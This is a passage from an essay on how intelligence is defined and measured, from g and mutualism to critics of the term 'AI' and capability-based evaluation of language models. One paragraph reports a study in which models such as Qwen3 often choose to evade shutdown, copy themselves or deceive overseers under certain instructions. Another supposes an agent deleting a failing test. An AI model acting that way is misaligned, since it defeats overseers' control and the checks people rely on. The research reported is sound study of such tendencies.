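Here x₁ and x₂ are the current levels of the two abilities, a₁ is a growth rate, and K₁ is the limit the first ability would reach by itself, which depends on the child's genes and environment. M is how strongly one ability helps the other grow. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂, so the first ability ends up Mx₂ above K₁.

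If M = 0.2 and a child's limits for vocabulary and reasoning are both 10, both abilities settle at 12.5. A second child has the same reasoning limit but a vocabulary limit of 15. That child's vocabulary settles at about 17.7 and reasoning at about 13.5, about a point higher than the first child's, even though their reasoning limits are the same. If the two limits are unrelated across a large group of children and vary equally, the final abilities still correlate at about 0.38, so a general factor can arise without a single source of differences.

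The model also explains why g appears more heritable as children get older. Its main weakness is that test scores from a single occasion can't distinguish it from Jensen's account. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model in which all the interactions are equally strong predicts the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Deciding between the two would take evidence about development. Gilles Gignac has argued that g is stable from the age of three, whereas mutualism predicts correlations that start weak and grow stronger. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was incorrect. Van der Maas and colleagues allow that a general cause, overlapping processes and mutualism might all contribute.

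In an earlier article, *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom worked out what mutualism would mean for the word "intelligence". They contrasted reading a total score as a measurement with reading it as an index. Several cheap thermometers agree because the temperature affects them all, and adding another thermometer doesn't change what is being measured. The Dow Jones Industrial Average summarises share prices without causing them, and swapping the companies in it makes it a different index.

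If IQ is like the Dow Jones, looking for a gene or brain area "for g" is as futile as looking for a gene "for health". There is also no single correct set of tests. People can choose whatever predicts success at school or work, and the authors suggest that the total might even include the number of books a person owns. They doubt that anyone should then call this "intelligence measurement". If psychologists insist on the phrase, the authors say, the only definition left is Boring's old one, that intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure.

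This argument depends on mutualism, or something like it, being true. It also doesn't explain why a count of books should belong in an index of intelligence when a person's height should not, if both predicted exam results. The index needs some prior idea of what it is an index of. In *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory*, Flynn (2014) thinks people who try to define intelligence confuse the broad concept that researchers start from with the more exact one that a theory supplies later. "Whatever the tests measure" is useless as a starting concept, because the people who wrote the first tests had to decide what to put in them.

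Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, holds that there is no general intelligence, only several cognitive capacities in tension with one another. Her main example is exploration and exploitation. A child who tries out unlikely ideas learns a lot about how the world works but is bad at getting things done, while an adult who sticks to what has worked before gets more done but learns less. In *Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions* (2020), she argues that a long, protected childhood lets people explore first and exploit later.

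Such a trade-off within each mind is compatible with the positive manifold, because it does not imply a negative correlation between people. A household that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but across a city, households with expensive houses also tend to have expensive cars, because some households have more money than others. Gopnik's point is a stronger objection to the idea that a mind can become better at everything at once, which is a different claim from Jensen's.

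### Acting intelligently

Behaviourists, who explain what people do by their circumstances and past learning, object to naming any inner quantity. On their view, people can solve problems intelligently without having an amount of intelligence inside them, just as they can drive carefully without having an amount of carefulness inside them. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, wrote in a passage posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2024) that intelligence is inferred from the behaviour that tests sample, and that analysing different kinds of intelligence means analysing different kinds of behaviour.

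Schlinger (2003), in *The Myth of Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is a myth if it means anything more than a label for various behaviors in their contexts. He wants psychologists to study the circumstances in which people produce those behaviors, and expects this to lead to better ways of teaching them. The British psychologist Michael Howe accepted "intelligence" as a description but denied that it explained anything. On this view, saying that a girl solves problems because she is intelligent is like saying that a firm makes money because it is profitable. In *Can IQ change?*, Howe also disputes the common view that IQ is fixed, and argues that interventions can produce lasting gains if they take account of a child's wider social circumstances.

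These are good reasons not to treat the word as an explanation, but they do not explain why the behaviors go together. Skinner came close to this problem in a 1968 book that Epstein (1994) quotes in *Behaviorism*. He wrote that people differ in how fast they learn and forget, and so in how large a repertoire they can acquire and keep. He presumed that intelligence tests mainly showed these differences, and added that "their nature is not clear". If one person learns faster than another across many different tasks, psychologists will want a name for that difference, even if they study only behavior.

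In the 1989 volume that Linn introduced, Humphreys keeps the word "intelligence" and defines it as the repertoire of intellectual skills that a person has acquired and has available at a particular time. Researchers decide by consensus which skills count as intellectual, and he says this consensus has lasted since the first tests. Unlike Boring, he distinguishes the repertoire from the test, which only samples it and may do so badly. A test in English, for example, is a poor sample of a repertoire in Spanish.

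He did not conclude that the repertoire should be broken up, and wrote that "intelligence is truly general." Reasoning and understanding language are near its centre because they correlate strongly with many other intellectual tasks, while repeating digits is at the edge. After several years of primary school, children's total scores on achievement tests correlate with their intelligence scores as highly as two intelligence tests do with each other.

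Humphreys's definition, unlike g, also makes it possible to say whether a whole population has become more intelligent. The average score of American soldiers rose by about one standard deviation between 1917 and 1942, so the median soldier of 1942 would have been above the 80th percentile in 1917. Young men had gained about three years of schooling in the meantime. To Humphreys, believing that "real" intelligence surely did not rise is like believing in the soul. By his definition it did rise, and he says the 18-year-olds of 1942 learned military skills faster.

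Jensen replies to this kind of definition by swapping "music" for "intelligence" in a sentence about teaching. The swap shows that defining intelligence as a repertoire departs from ordinary English, which Humphreys readily admits. A more serious difficulty is that two people with the same repertoire may have needed very different amounts of teaching to acquire it, and many people would say that the one who needed less teaching is more intelligent.

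John Horn, in the same volume, rejects a single general concept of intelligence as a guide to research. He proposes several distinct intelligences, citing evidence that they develop differently over people's lives. A total score can hide these differences, because one ability may fall while another rises.

### What separate scores add to a forecast

Defenders of the total score reply that it predicts what people go on to do and that separate scores add little. Lubinski (2025) calls the measurement of human abilities the most pragmatically effective field in the behavioral sciences, and also the most maligned. Lubinski (2004) reports that Humphreys, another defender, considered a general intelligence test the most important single test for vocational guidance.

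Malcolm Ree, James Earles and Mark Teachout tested the claim in *Predicting Job Performance: Not Much More than g* (1994). They compared the scores of 1,036 US Air Force enlistees in seven jobs on the armed forces' aptitude tests with how well they later did sample tasks from their jobs. The researchers first predicted performance from a general score, then added what the tests measured apart from it. This raised the correlation with performance by only about 0.02 on average.

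This result supports using a total score but is little evidence of what the total is. Their general score was the first principal component, a weighted sum of the test scores, which is the kind of index that van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom recommend. Such an index can predict an outcome well without causing it. Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?*, thinks such findings led psychologists to give up research on specific abilities in the workplace too soon.

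*Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), by Ian Deary and colleagues, followed more than 70,000 English children. A general factor from tests taken at age 11 correlated very strongly, at 0.81, with a general factor from national examinations at 16. But the relationship varied a great deal by subject. The factor from the age-11 tests accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics results and 18.1% in art and design, so a school would learn much less from a total test score about who would do well in art than about who would do well in mathematics.

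Estimates of how strongly general ability correlates with job performance have fallen. For many years psychologists cited Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 estimate of 0.51. Employers mostly hire people with higher scores, which narrows the range of scores and weakens the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that many of these adjustments had been too large, and put the figure at 0.31. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues analysed 113 studies from this century, covering 40,740 workers, and got 0.22. The estimated share of the variation in job performance associated with test scores has therefore fallen from 26% to about 10%, and then to about 5%.

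The lower figures weaken the case for relying on a total score in hiring, but they don't show that a profile of separate scores would do better. Separate scores come from the same tests, and researchers have adjusted their correlations in similar ways. Evidence that particular abilities predict success in particular jobs would help the supporters of profiles, but the Air Force study found little of it.

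Tests have uses other than forecasting across a large group, however. Separate scores may also improve predictions only slightly on average but considerably for the few people whose scores are very uneven. A teacher who wants to know why a talkative boy can't follow a diagram needs his verbal and spatial scores, because their average might look ordinary. Gottfredson, writing about a widely used intelligence test for children, distinguishes the profile, which compares one child's abilities with each other, from the total, which compares children with one another.

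## Campaigners and critics who stopped saying "artificial intelligence"

Some critics of the technology industry doubt that "artificial intelligence" describes anything in particular and have stopped using the phrase. Their complaint is more about power than measurement, because they think the phrase makes software look mysterious and draws attention away from the companies that sell it.

### The Georgetown center's four rules

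In March 2022 the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown's law school announced that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its own work. Emily Tucker, its executive director, gave the reasons in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022). She argues that writers use these terms in place of descriptions that would show an average person how a technology works, and that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize".

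In her account, people started talking about intelligent machines because of marketing, not because computers had become intelligent. Weak regulation had let companies gather enormous amounts of data, and they applied enormous processing power to it and marketed the results as AI. She quotes the technology critic Meredith Whittaker, who dates the change to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Whittaker says large companies then rebranded machine learning as AI and presented it as a scientific breakthrough.

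Tucker also cites a 2021 research brief by the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues. She concluded from it that people don't know what AI is and assume it is smarter than they are. Participants talked about giving an algorithm "good data" but didn't seem to realise that somebody had built the algorithm, and they thought of its predictions as a kind of divination. But both observations concern predictive algorithms, which is already a more specific name than "AI". They are evidence that people misunderstand the technology, but not that the word "AI" causes the misunderstanding. Researchers can test that better by varying the wording in an experiment.

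In place of the three terms, the center's staff would follow four rules:

1. Be as specific as possible about what the technology is and how it works.
2. Point out where corporate or government secrecy prevents the writer from understanding it.
3. Name the companies that make and spread it.
4. Attribute actions to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology.

Tucker illustrates each rule with a different sentence, but the rules are easier to understand when all four are applied to the same sentence, such as this invented example: "The city's AI decides which job applicants get an interview."

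- Under the first rule, "AI" becomes "software that scores how closely an application resembles those of people the city hired before".
- Under the second, the writer adds that nobody outside the seller knows which details raise a score, because the seller treats this as a trade secret.
- Under the third, the seller gets its name, say Brightpath.
- Under the fourth, "decides" needs a human subject, so the writer has to find out who turns scores into interviews.

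The result might read, "City officials interview only applicants who score above 70 on software from Brightpath. Brightpath's engineers built it to measure how closely an application resembles those of people the city hired before. We don't know which details raise a score, because Brightpath treats that as a trade secret."

The longer version has 47 words instead of ten and is much better. A rejected applicant now knows whom to ask about the cutoff, and may wonder how fair the city's earlier hiring was. But the rules seem to do more good than the ban, because most of the improvement comes from facts that somebody had to find, and a writer could add nearly all of them to a sentence that still contained "AI". A writer could also obey the ban and tell the applicant nothing useful, for example by writing "An automated system selects candidates for interview."

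Tucker calls the ban a "creative practice" meant to support intellectual discipline, and she doesn't present it as a taboo for everyone. She expects each new context to need somewhat different wording.

### Turing's question

Tucker explains the decision through Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a person and a computer without seeing them and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

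Tucker thinks Turing's prediction about language came true but his prediction about computers did not. Journalists and scholars routinely write that machines judge, interpret, decide and learn, but in 2022 she saw no sign that a computer would soon pass reliably for a person. She also thinks Turing hoped to make it almost impossible to ask whether machines can think. She wants people to be able to keep asking that question, because it requires them to ask what it means for a human being to think.

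This is a doubtful reading of Turing. Tucker says Turing never presented the two questions as versions of one another, but in his opening paragraph he says he will replace the old question with another, "which is closely related to it and is expressed in relatively unambiguous words". In *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh similarly calls the game a "more tractable replacement". Turing's sentence about the end of the century is a forecast and expresses no wish that people should stop asking anything.

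Turing treated "think" in a way close to Chalmers's method of elimination. He set aside a disputed word and looked for a question people could settle without it. Tucker's first rule does something similar with "AI", so she has more in common with Turing than she allows. Unlike her, he expected the word he set aside to come back into use.

### SALAMI, "mathy maths" and automation

Quintarelli proposed his replacement, SALAMI, in a blog post in November 2019. He invited readers to ask whether SALAMI would develop consciousness or have emotions, and whether a person could fall in love with one. Mark Hurst repeats these questions in Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025) and thinks they show that the same questions about AI were always ridiculous.

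Jensen's swap of "music" for "intelligence" worked in the same way. Such a swap can reveal what people associate with a word, but it can't answer the question, because a silly name makes any question sound silly. "Can three pounds of fat and water fall in love?" sounds absurd, yet the answer is yes, because the phrase roughly describes a human brain.

People who liked the SALAMI joke still criticized the words the acronym stands for. The day after Quintarelli shared the post on an Italian mailing list, a member named Giacomo (2019) replied that "Learning" was still too anthropomorphic and that these were actual software, "bugs included", rather than algorithms. He suggested "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", which keeps the acronym. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) object instead to "Systematic", because it implies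 that research in the field is always systematic.

The philosopher David Gunkel's more serious objection, in *AI is not intelligent*, is that SALAMI fits machine learning but not older programs, which apply hand-written rules to symbols. The same is true of "applied statistics", which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested. Gunkel would go back to "cybernetics", Norbert Wiener's name from the 1940s for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The standard example in cybernetics is a thermostat. We can explain how it regulates a room's temperature without asking whether it understands heat.

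SALAMI has had a little success in Italy. Maria Chiara Pievatolo of the University of Pisa used it in a 2024 talk on open science, *Uomini, dati e SALAMI*. One of her headings is "SALAMI e copyright", where "AI" would have worked just as well. If people use the new name this way, it has become a synonym for "AI", the outcome Yudkowsky warned about.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna recommend SALAMI, "mathy maths" and "a racist pile of linear algebra" in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Creative Good quotes them as saying that "AI" is "a marketing term" and "doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies". Readers who don't want a joke can imagine quotation marks around "AI".

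They also have a serious substitute, "automation", which they think covers much of what people now call AI. They don't regard automation as bad in itself. An automatic blood-pressure monitor in a doctor's office takes over a routine task and frees the staff for more important work. "Automation" is more useful than the joke names because anybody who hears that a company has automated something will want to know what the task was and who used to do it. But it is also broader than "AI", since it covers even dishwashers, so it hardly solves the problem of lumping unlike technologies together.

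### A name for a grant application

John McCarthy's account of how he chose the term "artificial intelligence" gives some support to the claim that it is a marketing term. In the early 1950s McCarthy, a mathematician, was editing a collection of papers with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. They called the book *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. So when he needed a name for a summer research project at Dartmouth College, for which he sought funding from the Rockefeller Foundation, he chose "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast".

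In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy gave a second motive for coining the term. He had wanted to escape association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. This history is awkward for Gunkel's proposal, but Gunkel knows it and sees it as a reason to reverse what was a political choice.

The computer scientist Yoav Artzi reports in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (2025) that he looked for something nefarious in the coining of the term and found only conventional academic marketing. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were at Dartmouth and had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, disliked the name and kept calling their subject "complex information processing" for some years. In a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh calls AI a brand but says he doesn't mean this as an insult.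 He thinks all academic disciplines are brands in a sense, but that AI is unusually vague about which methods it covers.

The name "artificial intelligence" was marketing, but it was also informative. McCarthy had wanted papers about language, games and reasoning, but the sober, exact title *Automata Studies* brought in papers about the mathematics of automata. The flashier name made his interests clearer. It also described a goal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could "in principle" be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. A research field can be named after its goal, just as a charity can call itself the Campaign to End Hunger without claiming to have ended it, but the name becomes misleading when a company puts it on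 a product.

A name's origin tells us little about its present use. According to the sagas, Erik the Red chose the name "Greenland" to attract settlers, and geographers still use it. Avoiding the term "AI" can also be marketing. In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott imagined a collapse of confidence in the field, after which everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Haigh says this had happened by 1989.

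### Wishful names

Eight years earlier, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott had already complained that programmers were labelling parts of their programs with words like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody could be convinced that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

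McDermott's proposal is narrower than the Georgetown ban. He worried about researchers fooling themselves, and he kept "artificial intelligence" in his own title. His remedy is also temporary, since researchers could restore a program's name once it performed well enough, whereas Tucker's fourth rule would rule this out however well the program performed.

The habit he attacked was widespread. The following year, Simon observed in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* that AI researchers probably used words such as "thinking" more freely than experimental psychologists did, because behaviourism had left the psychologists suspicious of mental terms.

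LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that researchers and companies now benefit from the ambiguity. They call the practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, benefits when the audience understands it in its usual sense, and falls back on the technical definition when somebody objects.

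One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title uses the word without quotation marks in the phrase "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Their other examples include a setting in Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that turns on "thinking" and makes the model write a longer text before answering. McDermott would have recognised this kind of naming, and would presumably have wanted to call the setting G0034 and check whether it improved the answers.

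LaCroix and colleagues think it is enough that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions reward the people who cause it, even if no one intends to deceive. They also think a footnote or quotation marks won't excuse a writer who knows how the public will understand a word.

The criticism of the chain-of-thought title is fair. But if glosslighting doesn't require intent, it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary borrowing of words in science. A physicist will say that a man holding a heavy suitcase still is doing no work on it, and nobody thinks the physicist means to mislead. LaCroix and colleagues answer that words from AI research reach the public much faster and with far more money behind them. They also accept that some borrowing has been fruitful. Algorithms that learn from "rewards" took the idea from behaviourist psychology, and neuroscientists later used those algorithms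 to explain how dopamine neurons fire. The paper's examples show what researchers, companies and headline writers have written, but its case about what readers came to believe rests mostly on the word "foreseeable".

### Does the word exaggerate what systems do?

Critics of the term "AI" tend to combine three complaints: that it exaggerates what systems do, hides who is responsible for them, and groups unlike technologies together. Each complaint can be true or false independently of the others, and progress since 2022 has affected them differently.

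Later evidence has most weakened the complaint about exaggeration. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the imitation game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators held simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and a program, then said which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that they would be right no more than 70% of the time. Without that instruction, they chose GPT-4.5 36% of the time and were right 64% of the time, which still meets his prediction. They chose ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

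Passing a test as narrow as five minutes of chat doesn't prove that GPT-4.5 was intelligent. But Tucker had argued that people were talking as if the computer Turing imagined already existed when it didn't, and by 2025 it did. The best systems of late 2026 provide more impressive evidence than conversation. They write large working programs with little help and have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so someone who hears "AI" and expects a machine that can do difficult intellectual work will be right about them.

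If the system's text is a correct proof, calling the performance "reasoning" doesn't exaggerate it. LaCroix and colleagues could reply that the system is still only producing text, but that describes how it works. The word might still exaggerate what goes on inside the system, or suggest experiences that it lacks, but whether the product does what the seller says is a separate question. There is also a risk of moving the standard once a program meets it. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh notes that when programs became better than people at chess, people agreed that chess needed no intelligence rather than declare computers their intellectual superiors.

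The complaint has become stronger for particular products. A program that ranks job applicants by adding up a few weighted numbers gains prestige from sharing the name "artificial intelligence" with a program that proves theorems, and it deserves less of that prestige as the best systems improve.

### Who is responsible?

The argument about responsibility does not depend on Tucker's premise. In one example, she rewrites "states use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits" as a sentence about states contracting with the company ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software. People decided to sign that contract, regardless of how capable the software is. If anything, the Turing-test results make the argument more urgent, because people who mistake a program for a person may also forget that a company wrote its instructions.

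The word "AI" is less clearly the cause, since "the algorithm rejected her claim" and "the system rejected her claim" also leave out the company. Naming the people involved gets harder with agents, programs that take many steps by themselves towards a goal. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent orders 4,000 umbrellas. The developer trained the model, the shop's owner gave it a credit card, and an employee told it to prepare for autumn, but none of them chose 4,000 umbrellas. A reporter should name all three, and will still have to explain how the agent got from the employee's instruction to the order.

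Luccioni and LaCroix also apply the argument to other critics. They say that people who protest against "AI" in general help to make it look like a single creature with a will of its own. They describe protest posters that show everything from killer robots and surveillance cameras to statistics about chatbots' water use. Companies benefit, they argue, because a warning that a product might destroy civilisation also advertises its power. That may well be true of some warnings, but it has no bearing on whether they are correct, because companies can profit from true statements too.

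### One name for unlike technologies

The complaint about lumping has the best historical evidence. In 1968 a team programming a robot at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a route-finding method that became a classic of AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier published a closely related method with no connection to AI, and nobody classified it as AI. Haigh concludes that whether people called work AI depended more on institutions and funding than on its technical content. "AI" now refers almost exclusively to neural networks, but from the 1970s to the 1990s it mostly meant programs that manipulated symbols, and researchers who worked on neural networks used names such as "pattern recognition".

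Luccioni and LaCroix identify three problems with the term "AI". People use it for methods, products, research programmes and imagined future machines, often switching between these meanings without saying so. No one has found criteria for AI that everybody accepts. And the things people call AI may have no common nature. Luccioni and LaCroix reasonably infer that a finding about one system can't be assumed to apply to another. They also conclude that policies for governing "AI" will necessarily fail, which is too strong, because governments inspect both salt and salmon as food though the two have little chemistry in common. They still use the term themselves, and they recommend better "AI literacy" as one remedy.

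This complaint applies less clearly to the newest systems than to Tucker's examples from 2022. Face matching, translation and chess used to need separate programs, so lumping them together misdescribed the software. A single general system can now translate a letter, describe a photograph and repair a program. "Large language model" is a more specific name for such a system but describes little of what it can do, and a full list of its uses would be very long. Tucker's first rule works well for software that scores job applicants, but less well for a system with no particular purpose.

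### What happens without "decides"

The fourth rule, never to attribute agency to technology, can make a system's behaviour harder to describe. Tucker's example is to write "machine training" instead of "machine learning", because training sounds like something a person does with a machine. But training and learning are different things. Engineers can train a model for a week and find that it has learned nothing, and it is difficult to say what went wrong without the verb "learn".

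Describing the mechanism doesn't always help. LaCroix and colleagues dislike the word "hallucination" for a language model's false statements, since the model has no perceptions. They write that a model that cites a nonexistent book is "producing a statistically-likely sequence given its training distribution". That is also true of a model that cites a real book, so the description doesn't tell a librarian whether the book exists. "Invented citation" would be a better replacement, although "invented" describes something people do.

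The problem is worse for agents. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. Other programmers can learn what to watch for from the sentence "The agent deleted the test instead of fixing the fault." To give the sentence a human subject, a writer would have to say that the programmer deleted the test, which is false, or that the developer released a model whose output included a deletion command. The second statement is true, but it would also be true if the agent had deleted a temporary file.

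Tucker worries that such verbs excuse the people responsible, but they don't have to. A newspaper can report that a dog bit a child, and a court can still hold the owner liable. "Decides" is riskier than "deleted" because it suggests that the software had the authority to settle the matter, which is a reason to restrict the word. A reporter might use "decides" to explain how a chess program chooses its moves but avoid using it for software in a story about hiring, writing instead, "The software ranked her 212th, and the city's hiring manager decided not to read past 200."

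## Describing AI systems by what they can do, in research and in law

Tucker's rule that writers should be as specific as possible is hard to follow for a general-purpose system. Researchers who test AI systems address this by reporting what the system did, on which tasks and under what conditions. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, makes this the basic description of an AI system. Hoscilowicz writes that "intelligence" lacks an agreed definition and may bring in assumptions from biology that make a conclusion true by definition. For example, people who hear that a program is intelligent may assume it wants to survive, as intelligent animals do, and then treat its intelligence as evidence that it will resist being switched off. Hoscilowicz prefers "capability", meaning what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol.

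The description has to include the test protocol, as Hoscilowicz's own experiment shows. It used 76 scenarios that tempt a model to evade shutdown, copy itself or deceive its overseers. When Hoscilowicz added a short instruction that put finishing the job first, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave such a response about 82% of the time. With an instruction to accept being overridden, the figure was about 3%. Any statement of how often Qwen3 resists control must therefore include the instructions it had. These figures measure what the model tends to do, so a list of capabilities would leave them out. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring such propensities as well.

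Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make a similar recommendation because they worry that people mistake fluent text for evidence of a mind. They want "capacity-specific terminology", which names what a system has demonstrably done. They would still allow mental words as shorthand if the writer makes their scope clear. Some of their rewrites achieve little. For example, they would replace "ChatGPT performs at a human level on this benchmark" (a fixed set of test questions for comparing systems) with a statement that researchers observe ChatGPT's outputs reaching a score similar to people's. The new wording implies less about what produced the score, but a reader of either version still needs to know what was on the test.

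In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as a research goal. People generally use the term for AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities, but they disagree about the details, so two people working towards AGI could have very different aims. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft it would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The word "general" is also unclear. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system performs to how much its performance surprises people. They recommend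 that researchers pursue many goals and describe each in highly specific language.

They consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better, and admit that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the problems. But they think the term's cultural associations would survive any definition, which is also why Jensen didn't want to redefine "intelligence". They add that people who adopt AGI as a goal usually want one goal for the whole field, and this objection applies to any single goal, however clearly worded. If the field insists on having one, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is much vaguer than most definitions of AGI.

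### The OECD's nine scales

A vocabulary of capabilities needs names and a way to assign a level to each. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, published such a vocabulary for policymakers, with nine scales. Three concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, the manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six are language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking); and knowledge, learning, and memory.

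In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD chose capabilities over tasks because a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of work tasks, and a typical task requires several skills. A minister can follow progress on nine capability scales, but not on ten thousand tasks.

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and level 5 covers performance that simulates every aspect of the human ability. Experts rate AI at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably. They use formal tests where these exist, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and rely on their own judgement where evidence is lacking. The evidence has large gaps for social interaction and creativity. Each rating describes the state of the art as a whole rather than any one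 product, and the system that earns the rating for vision may be unable to hold a conversation.

The OECD calls this a beta version and acknowledges its faults. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so level 3 may not mean the same on two of them. The experts settled their ratings in November 2024, and AI has progressed so much since then that the ratings are now mainly of historical interest. The scales should stay useful for longer, because human abilities change little. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD has since compared the scales with the requirements of different occupations. That comparison would be hard to make with a single rating of "intelligence".

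Some general terms remain. One of the nine scales still has "intelligence" in its name, and the OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale might serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But people could check this definition scale by scale, and a policymaker who dislikes the phrase could report the nine levels instead.

### Rating questions by what they demand

The OECD's experts assign levels to AI. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead assign levels to test questions, using 18 scales, and then calculate each system's levels from its answers.

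| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences such as mathematics; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
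| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to 5 and above. A rubric describes each level and gives three sample questions for it. In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

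The last two scales, volume and atypicality, keep other kinds of difficulty from distorting the first sixteen. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. A question made of ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a single sum, but it doesn't require more skill at arithmetic, so it should score higher only on volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared already in books or online, from which a model might have memorised the answer. The researchers also record how hard each answer is to guess.

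OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed levels.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale, and plotted the share the model got right at each level. The model's ability is the level at which a curve through these points crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, so its chance of answering one of these questions correctly is above 50% at level 3 and below 50% at level 5.

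An ability in this sense is more stable than an ordinary test score. Llama answered 62% of those natural-science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike g, which requires a group to compare, Zhou and colleagues' measure requires only one model's answers, and testing other models doesn't change the result.

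Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands gives a rough forecast of whether the model will answer correctly. Suppose there were only four scales, and a model had abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2. It would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because on the second scale the demand is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

To improve forecasts, the researchers trained a small statistical program on the demand ratings and a model's past successes and failures. They scored the program by how often it rated a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training, and 0.75 for entire benchmarks left out of training. For comparison, they trained a language model to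 predict success from the text of the questions. It also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones, and it did much worse on new benchmarks. It needed 300 hours of training for each model, compared with four seconds for the program that used demand ratings.

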